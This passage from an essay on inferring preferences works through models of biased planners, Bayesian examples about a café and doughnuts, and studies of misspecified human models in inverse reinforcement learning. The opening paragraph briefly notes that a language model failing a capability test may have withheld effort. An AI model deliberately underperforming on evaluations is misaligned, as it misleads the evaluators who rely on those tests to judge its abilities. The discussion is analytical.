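Researchers now infer preferences from the choices of language models, and run into the same difficulties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function, and finds that the fit improves as models become more capable. More capable models may have clearer values, or they may answer more reliably, which in the Boltzmann model means a higher $\beta$ with the same differences in value. A utility function can also summarise consistent answers that come from imitating a character or from a trained habit of responding, and those answers may not match what the model does when it carries out a task. Tests of ability resemble the offer to the man by the lake. If a model solves a problem without outside help or a leaked answer, it has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability,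 but it may also have misread the instructions, learned in training to decline such requests, or withheld effort. Evaluators can reword the task, allow more attempts or train the model on similar problems. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence of inability, though how much better depends on whether evaluators have reason to think the model was trying.

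## Inferring goals with an assumed or learned model of bias

An evaluator who assumes that a language model is trying rules out some planners, and so does an economist who assumes that a woman's liking for money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. An observer who has ruled out enough planners can use behaviour as evidence about the reward function and the planner together. Methods for inferring the two use different algorithms, but their conclusions depend mostly on which planners they exclude.

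In the most common recipe, the observer gives a prior probability to each reward function and to each planner on a short list, works out how probable each pair makes the observed actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(R, p \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P(p)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, R, p).$$

The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to every planner-reward pair. The probability of a reward function is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

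### An update by hand

Suppose a woman is equally likely to value lunch from the café or doughnuts more. There is an 80 per cent chance that her planner is unbiased and a 20 per cent chance that it is tempted. On some days she walks past the doughnut shop, and on others she orders lunch from her desk in the morning. If her planner is unbiased, she gets the lunch she values more 90 per cent of the time, whether she walks or orders. If it is tempted, the same is true when she orders, but when she walks past the shop she gets doughnuts 90 per cent of the time, whichever lunch she values more.

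On Monday she walks and eats doughnuts. On Tuesday she orders from the café.

| Values more | Planner | Prior | Probability of Monday's choice | Probability of Tuesday's choice | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Unbiased | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7% | 22% |
| Café | Tempted | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16% | 50% |
| Doughnuts | Unbiased | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 62% | 22% |
| Doughnuts | Tempted | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16% | 6% |

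The product for the second row is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The products for all four rows add up to 0.162, so this pair has half the probability. After Monday the observer is 78 per cent sure that she prefers doughnuts, and after Tuesday 72 per cent sure that she prefers the café. If Wednesday and Thursday repeat the pattern, the probability that she prefers the café and gives in to temptation rises to 90 per cent.

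The observer learned this much only because the list allowed for a bias on walks and none at her desk. Suppose we add a planner for someone who orders in front of her colleagues and wants to look healthy. She picks the café 90 per cent of the time when she orders, whatever she values, and follows her own taste on walks. A doughnut lover with this planner makes each of the observed choices with probability 0.9, and so does a café lover who gives in to temptation on walks. If the two planners have the same prior, these explanations stay equally likely however many lunches the observer sees. An observer who left this planner off the list would become surer every week that she prefers the café, and could not detect the omission from her choices.

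The observer can detect a faulty list if no pair on it predicts the behaviour well. If the woman ate at the café on every walk and ordered doughnuts from her desk, the best pair in the table would give each such couple of days a probability of only 0.09, so the observer would soon have reason to look for another planner.

### Restaurants on a map

Evans and colleagues applied this approach to simulated pedestrians choosing where to eat. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a moment later, so a doughnut shop can have high utility at first and low utility afterwards. The pedestrian may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may be a naïve hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, or not discount at all. Evans and colleagues used a uniform prior over fixed parameter ranges and computed the posterior by enumerating a grid of all parameter combinations.

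A person's whole route can reveal more about their preferences than their final choice of where to eat. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but turns off into a doughnut shop on the way, although an identical branch was nearer to where she started. If she simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the café and could resist temptation, she would have kept going. Under the model, therefore, either her choices are very noisy or she is naïve about temptation. If she is naïve, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in.

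Another pedestrian, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen that the doughnuts would tempt her. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have been heading there, believing it was open. The posterior includes both explanations and links them to her utilities, since the false belief explains the route only if she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. The 120 participants who knew that the pedestrians had accurate beliefs, and had seen them choose the café before, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote explanations without that background. For each route, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. Both these participants and the model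 favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation, which can explain the routes only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

In the last experiment, a pedestrian ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants judged that she did. The margin of error on the participants' figure was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Still, many did not simply count her choices, whereas a model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

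The model's agreement with human judges shows that they share assumptions about how people go wrong. It is weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are correct, because the pedestrians were drawings with no real values to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues listed an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work. The model also assigns utility to restaurants rather than to exercise, so it would infer that someone who walks the long way for exercise is resisting doughnuts. Observing one lunch trip could not reveal this mistake, but it would become clear if she kept taking the long route after the doughnut shop had closed for good.

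### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues wrote each bias into the model by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. Their network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. The same procedure can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

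Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot determine both a demonstrator's planner and its rewards, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the observer knows the demonstrator's reward function for 7,000 maps, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network that models the planner first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, and training then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

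The demonstrators were simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naïve and one sophisticated), and another could see only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and so took risky short cuts, while an underconfident agent made long detours around penalties. Each of these six also had a noisy copy, making twelve demonstrators. A method is scored by the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

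| Method | Score, average of 12 demonstrators | Score, optimal demonstrator | Score, optimal with noise | Moves predicted in new mazes, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67% | 87% | 9% | 61% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 80% | 74% | 91% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 62% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 91% | 64% |
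| Planner and rewards learned together, from no particular start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning software in place of the network, assuming near-optimality | 72% | 98% | 9% | 26% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than giving the same network a fixed assumption. Without the restrictions (fifth row), the method predicted the demonstrator's moves in mazes with changed walls better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The last row, for the optimal demonstrator, shows nearly all the reward but few correct predictions. Several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard for any method to predict the right one. Accurate prediction therefore did not indicate whether a method had found the reward function.

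The gains were limited because the network was a poor planner. With an optimal demonstrator, it lost about ten percentage points compared with an exact planner. The exact planner also did better than the planner learned from known rewards for all six demonstrators without noise, even though the exact planner made no allowance for their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for demonstrators that err only systematically. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner usually did much worse, but the comparison did not include an exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have closed the gap.

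If the supposedly known rewards are wrong, the error ends up in the learned planner. Suppose the observer believes that a commuter wants the fastest way to work, but she actually takes the river path because she enjoys it. The network will model her as overestimating how fast the path is, reproduce her commute perfectly, and apply the imaginary bias to her weekend walks. The observer can more easily detect that a person plans differently in different kinds of task, because the learned planner will fail on a new kind of task whose reward the observer knows. The observer cannot test the assumption of near-optimality this way, because the negated planner and reward function fit the same data.

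Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and fixing the bias in advance. Methods that specify how a certain kind of mistake arises, but not its size or timing, roughly follow this recommendation.

### Planners that search only part of the way

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The agent considers a random number of possibilities each time, and very short or very long searches are unlikely. The observer keeps a collection of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, and discards guesses that stop matching the agent's actions.

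In one puzzle, an agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead may use its key on the first door towards its gem and then find that it needs another. Suppose such an agent would open that door with probability 0.6 if it wanted the gem behind it, and with probability 0.05 if it wanted a yellow gem that needs no key. Opening the door then favours the locked gem by 12 to 1. A Boltzmann model works from the true value of each action, and opening the door makes the locked gem unreachable. Suppose the model therefore gives an agent that wants the locked gem only a 0.02 chance of opening the door, with the probability for the yellow gem still 0.05. The same action then favours the yellow gem by 2.5 to 1, and a helper relying on this model would bring the wrong gem.

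Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten such journeys, more than half of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation with people's inferences was 0.89 for their method and 0.51 for a Boltzmann model, which had the advantage of being given the journeys in advance. They also tested the method on five people who solved puzzles themselves. This test matters more because the true goals were known. Three-quarters of the way through, the goal the method rated most likely was correct 79 per cent of the time when there were three gems to choose from, and 73 per cent of the time when the goal was to spell one of five words with blocks.

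*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as stacking blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear", or may carry out an action that it did not plan. The size of an error helps to distinguish slips in action from failures of planning. Someone who turns back for their keys one step outside the door may have made a slip, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan. In the gem puzzle, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with those of 18 people. It did slightly worse than models with only random action errors when the agent made errors of that kind, and better when the agent made planning mistakes.

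Both methods assign probabilities to a fixed list of goals, and these add up to one even if the agent wants none of them. An observer using either method would conclude that an agent exploring the maze out of curiosity wants a gem. The agent's path might eventually fit no plan on the list, which would suggest that the conclusion is wrong. But if the agent happened to open the doors to the red gem in the usual order, its path would be exactly what the observer expects from an agent that wants the red gem.

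Later methods assume less about the planner. Jacob and colleagues infer the amount of search together with the reward function. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what a driver tends to notice. A driver who passes close to a parked car may not mind the risk or may not have seen the car, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning allows only for the first explanation. The drivers in their test were artificial agents placed in recorded traffic scenes, so the test shows that the calculation works on a large problem but does not show that real drivers allocate attention as the model assumes.

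*AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model. The system proposes a set of mental variables, such as a goal and a belief, infers their values from behaviour, and adjusts the set if it seems inadequate. The observer is therefore less likely to overlook an obvious explanation. This doesn't help when two models fit the behaviour equally well, such as the tempted café lover and the embarrassed doughnut lover, because the choice then depends on how the system ranks them.

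### Sets of feasible rewards

All these methods need to specify how probable each action is under each explanation. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Their method returns every reward function consistent with those limits.

Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of the time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The demonstrator's average reward is then the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)$, written $r \cdot d_k$. If the declared limit is $\varepsilon_k$, a reward function is feasible when

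$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\leq\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where the maximum covers every way of behaving that the environment allows. To fix the units, the rewards are never negative and add up to one.

Suppose the café is worth $x$ to the woman and doughnuts are worth $1-x$, and she eats at the café nine days out of ten. If the café is better, she loses $0.2x - 0.1$ a day compared with always going there. If doughnuts are better, she loses $0.9 - 1.8x$ a day compared with always having doughnuts.

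| Declared limit | Feasible values of the café |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 only |

The limit excludes the explanation that she hates the café and goes there by mistake, since a value of 0.1 would mean a loss of 0.72 a day. The limit is the method's normative assumption. Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free because it has no formula for the probability of an action, but the limit still restricts the planner.

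If the café is really worth 0.9 to her, she loses 0.08 a day. A limit of 0.1 on her daily loss is then true, and the feasible set contains the right answer. A limit of 0.05 is false and excludes it. With a limit of zero, the only possible conclusion is that she doesn't care where she eats, because anyone with a preference would lose something by going to the doughnut shop one day in ten. The data could not show that either of these last two limits is false, because a reward function with the same value everywhere makes every policy optimal. That function satisfies any set of limits, so the feasible set is never empty.

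If all the limits are true, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, and the true reward function always stays in it. Kim and colleagues measure what is left by a gap, which is the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward function still in the set. They prove that the gap is at most

$$\min_{(d,\,\varepsilon)} \left\{\, \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \,\right\},$$

where $d^*$ describes the best policy and the minimum covers all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their limits. With a limit of 0.1, the woman's behaviour differs from always eating at the café by 0.1 for each lunch, or 0.2 in total, so the bound is 0.3. The actual gap is 0.11, which occurs when the café is worth 0.44.

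Another theorem covers groups in which nobody comes close to the best policy. The gap is still small if, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. This requires limits that are nearly tight as well as true. A generous limit is safe but excludes little, and a strict one excludes more but may exclude the truth. (Poiani and colleagues had shown in 2024 that suboptimal demonstrators narrow the set when the observer also has an optimal one.)

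A reward function with a small gap can also be useless to a helper, since one that is the same everywhere has a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward function that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be poor, such as acting at random. In the lunch example with a limit of 0.1, this gives the café a value of 1, which is too high but leads a helper to the right restaurant.

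They tested the method in a 20-by-20 maze with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, so none was good, but together they knew all 20. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward function to all the demonstrators' behaviour under a Boltzmann-like model. The figures show how much the truly best policy would lose under the inferred reward function.

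| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns to walk past it too. The feasible-set method can learn from the one demonstrator who takes it.

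Kim and colleagues also trained a reward model, built on a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The reward model scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The baseline averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

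The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because in the maze the baseline's rationality parameter was fixed at 1 for everyone rather than estimated. A bigger problem is how to set the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. This is practical for mazes and arithmetic, where someone can check the result. It is harder to do for a person's real wants, because an observer would already need to know a good deal about what she wants to say how far she falls short of it.

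### Demonstrators of differing skill

Other recent methods try to estimate skill instead of requiring the observer to specify it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one, in unknown proportions, and tries to extract the good policy. Suppose one driver takes the bridge on 90 per cent of trips and the tunnel on the rest, and another takes the bridge on 60 per cent. Their skill levels are 0.9 and 0.6 if the bridge is the good choice, but 0.1 and 0.4 if the tunnel is. Both interpretations fit the behaviour, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that most demonstrators follow the good policy more often than the bad one.

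The assumption that all demonstrators share the same bad habits is easier to check. If it holds, everyone's behaviour is a weighted average of the same two policies. Records of three drivers who each take a different road on most trips would disprove the assumption, because no two policies can be averaged to produce all three patterns of behaviour.

A rater's skill can also vary from one judgement to the next. AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the Boltzmann parameter with the rater's particular choice instead of the whole situation. If raters tend to favour long answers, lowering the parameter for every comparison between a long and a short answer would also give less weight to raters who resisted the bias and chose the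 short one. But whoever sets the parameter has to decide which judgements the bias produced, and a rater who picks the long answer for its detail looks the same as one who was merely impressed by its length.

A demonstrator's skill may also improve while they are being observed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. One of their assumptions is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning the average loss per choice shrinks to zero. An observer who always guesses that the learner's latest choice is the best one then does nearly as well as the learner. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards, because once the viewer watches only thrillers, the record doesn't show whether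 comedies are almost as good or unbearable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the truth. If $\beta$ is 1 and, over a long record, she watches thrillers 70 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent, thrillers are worth about 0.85 more to her than comedies. The observer must know $\beta$, and must also know the sum of all the rewards to fix the zero point.

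Both results require the learner to discover her mistakes eventually. The woman who thinks the café is shut never goes in to check, so she never learns it is open. Her record looks like that of someone who tried everything and settled on doughnuts, so an observer who assumed she had learned from experience would conclude that doughnuts are best for her.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an observer could detect a bias in how someone learns. The paper's user chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but may misperceive the results. Suppose she recognises 80 per cent of successes and mistakes 20 per cent of failures for successes. Options that really succeed 90 and 40 per cent of the time then seem to succeed 74 and 44 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded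 74 and 44 per cent of the time would be just as likely as she is to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know the true rates, can therefore only guess which user is biased.

They also show that an experiment can reveal confirmation bias, in which a user dismisses bad results from an option she already believes is good. The observer makes her favoured option fail many times in a row while she keeps using it, then lets her choose freely. An unbiased user switches, while a biased one stays. If the user was confident enough in the option at the start, a long enough run of failures makes the chance of misclassifying her as small as the observer likes. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on her beliefs. For example, a user who overlooks some successes still notices every failure and switches, just as an unbiased user would.

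The guarantee covers only users who care about success and differ in how they perceive it. A woman who keeps going to a café that gets her order wrong may be ignoring the evidence, or she may like the owner and not mind what she eats. The test classifies her as biased in both cases, and more wrong orders would only make the observer more confident that she is biased.

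## What an inaccurate model of the agent costs

The test wrongly labelled a café's loyal customer as biased because its model didn't allow for a customer who likes the owner. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, so observers will always work with models that are partly wrong. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. The error may also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when an agent doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the model still implies a definite reward function, but not necessarily the agent's own.

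### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define when an observer can infer preferences well enough despite an inaccurate model of the agent. Let $f$ be the planner the observer assumes and $g$ the agent's actual planner. An agent with reward function $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and the observer looks for a reward function $R_h$ such that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed planner is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires that the observer would get close enough if $f$ were correct, and that $g$ never produces a policy that is impossible under $f$.

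"Close enough" can mean that $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best option is unavailable. If a café is shut, a helper who knows only that a woman likes it best can't tell whether to bring her soup or doughnuts instead.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
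|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |

In the maximum causal entropy version of the Boltzmann model, the agent gets a bonus for randomising, so it values having options. If the weight on randomness is 1 and we ignore discounting, a street with five lunches worth 9 each is worth $9 + \log 5$, or about 10.6, to this agent, so it goes there more often than to a café worth 10.

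The Boltzmann model does much better than the assumption of optimality, but its tolerance for error is limited. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only if the same $\beta$ applies in every situation, and it did not for the woman who was less reliable about pensions than about lunches. The tolerance in the last column does not cover people who usually give in to temptation, because their most common action is not the best one. Where the tolerance does apply, the observer could have found the optimal policy without inference, by noting what the agent does most often in each state.

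None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the looser standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a reward function with similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Simply comparing the numbers would be misleading, because very different numbers can express the same preferences. For two outcomes, rewards of 10 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 1,000 and 400. Similar numbers can also express opposite preferences, as when rewards of 0.01 and 0 are swapped.

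They compare reward functions using the STARC distance. It replaces each reward function with the numerically smallest one that differs from it only by reward shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. It then scales both replacements to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.7 apart, and a reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't.

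If a woman faces the same three lunches every day, we can compare sets of rewards by subtracting the average from each set and scaling the results. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her, doughnuts 4 and soup 1.

| Inferred rewards for café, doughnuts, soup | STARC distance from hers |
|---|---|
| 20, 8, 2 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 4 | 0.33 |
| 4, 10, 1 | 0.65 |
| 1, 7, 10 | 1 |

The STARC distance is useful because it bounds regret. If a helper switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high as the old one, the loss under the true reward function is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. An assumed planner is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification if the inferred reward function is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one and the same side conditions as before hold.

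### Very small errors in the model

For any planner whose policies change smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann planner, the distance can reach 1 however slightly the observed policy differs from the one the model predicts. A woman with $\beta = 1$ who values the café 0.02 more than doughnuts goes to the café 50.5 per cent of the time. If she valued doughnuts 0.02 more, she would go to the café 49.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point therefore reverses her inferred preferences and produces a distance of 1.

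That example is less alarming than it sounds, because she loses only 0.02 if a helper brings her the wrong lunch. Skalse and Abate also don't find it worrying by itself, since few agents are so close to indifferent. But they prove that excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave the agent with just as little to gain or lose.

The theorems show that errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are more serious. If either differs at all from the truth, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. A wrong $\beta$ still does no harm.

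The street with the café shows how this happens. Suppose the woman discounts by 0.89 per step and values the café at 10 and doughnuts, one step further on, at 4. Walking on is worth 0.89 × 4 = 3.56 to her. Because her choices are noisy, the observer can work out that going in is worth 6.44 more to her than walking on. But the observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.90. Under that assumption, both inferred reward functions in this table fit the 6.44 difference.

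| Reward function | Café | Walking on | Doughnuts | Total for walking on, at 0.90 | Total for walking on, at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.56 |
| Inferred, modest | 10 | 0 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 3.52 |
| Inferred, extreme | 10 | 900 | −996.04 | 3.56 | 13.52 |

If the observer infers the modest function, the error is trivial. If the observer infers the extreme one and a helper later corrects the discount factor to 0.89, the correction causes harm, because the helper will then take her past the café to a lunch that she supposedly detests. As long as the helper keeps planning with 0.90 on the same street, the two errors cancel and it will lead her to the café with either function.

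Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of wrong dynamics with a grid on slippery ground, where a step to the right lands right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. The two rewards are indistinguishable on slippery ground, but on firm ground the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

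The closer the assumed dynamics are to the truth, the more unusual the rewards must be to cause a reversal. If the ground slipped only 2 per cent of the time, each diagonal would have to be worth 99. Few people care that much about landing diagonally, but many care a great deal about some rare events. Suppose a driver is indifferent to taking a shortcut that saves her time worth 5 but adds 1 in 10,000 to her risk of a crash. A crash must then be a loss of 50,000 to her, but an observer who thinks the added risk is 2 in 10,000 will infer a loss of only 25,000. A safety device that costs the equivalent of 40 and prevents a crash with probability 1 in 1,000 is worth 50 to her, but a helper relying on the inferred figure will value it at 25 and advise her not to buy it.

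These theorems concern the worst case, so a guarantee fails if the observer confuses even one pair of reward functions, however unlikely that pair is. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the reward functions under consideration. For example, an observer who knows that nobody values walking past a café at 900 can discard the extreme function above. But it is hard to discard enough functions without also discarding the true one.

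### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a few numbers $\theta$ determine the reward function, and that the observer picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed planner. They measure the error in that planner by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the agent's real choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability under the model.

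Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, there is then a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true $\theta$ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible. This demonstrator's policy has a narrow spike of probability at each recorded action. Such a driver would be quite likely to turn the wheel 10.3 degrees, because that is in the record, but very unlikely to turn it 10.2 or 10.4. Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that real drivers behave this way.

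Their main theorem excludes such drivers. It assumes that a unique $\theta$ best explains the data, and that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as $\theta$ changes, by at least some amount $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ the true one, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the real and assumed policies. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Intuitively, the condition about curvature means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem where the condition fails, but think that many natural biases satisfy it.

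They also bound the divergence itself for agents with wrong beliefs about the dynamics or a wrong discount factor. For a discount factor, the bound is

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This shrinks to zero as the error does, but it is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it comes to 3.6. A model that gave a 2.6 per cent chance to something the agent always does would be that far off. The formula therefore promises that better models eventually help, and says little about how good a particular model is.

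The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are both correct, although they look contradictory. The assumptions in Hong and colleagues' theorem rule out the cases on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend. In the café example, the extreme reward function comes from changing the rewards for walking on and for doughnuts together, in a way that leaves behaviour unchanged. If $\theta$ includes both rewards, no unique value of $\theta$ explains the data, and the probabilities don't curve in the direction of that change. An observer who knows that walking on earns nothing has only the value of doughnuts left to infer, and gets 3.96 instead of 4.

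The two papers also measure error differently. If the true $\theta$ is 0.01 and the inferred one is −0.01, the squared error is tiny although every preference is reversed. Skalse and Abate criticise squared error for this reason, and add that a unique best explanation rarely exists in practice and that the curvature condition is hard to interpret. I think the disagreement depends on how much an observer knows in advance. If the observer has a short and correct list of possible reward functions, small errors in the planner do limited damage, but without such a list the damage has no limit.

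Later guarantees are similar. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward function near the true one, and shows that the learned function carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. That covers someone slightly mistaken about the task, but it offers little for a woman who gives in to the temptation of doughnuts every day, since her behaviour fits a strong liking for them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't see the full state and has to estimate it with an inexact model. Part of the error in the inferred rewards then comes from limited data and part from the inexact model, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the second part if the model stays wrong.

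### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in inferred preferences grows in proportion to the error in the model of the agent. In three small mazes, a simulated agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth more. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The observer had to infer the goal's value and assumed a Boltzmann-like agent, but the real agent either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred value rose with the divergence between the assumed and actual policies, but less than proportionally. The same happened in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of a landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished training.

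Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were good pilots would place the pad too near the middle. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group and used mixtures of this program and a near-optimal pilot as the observer's model of the players. The more closely the mixture resembled the human players, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

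This is useful evidence because the bias was real and nobody had designed it. The test was also favourable, because only one number was unknown and each improvement brought the model directly closer to the policy it was supposed to explain. A psychologist refining a theory of human error cannot count on each change bringing the theory closer to human behaviour, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to offset it.

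The experimenters placed the pad in the game themselves, so they knew the right answer, an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Chan and colleagues explain that they used only simulated people in their own experiments because checking an inferred reward function against a real person's requires first finding out what the person wants. Whatever experimenters conclude from behaviour or from answers to questions depends on their own assumptions about that person's biases, and if those assumptions are wrong, the check will confirm the mistake.

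### What biased behaviour can reveal

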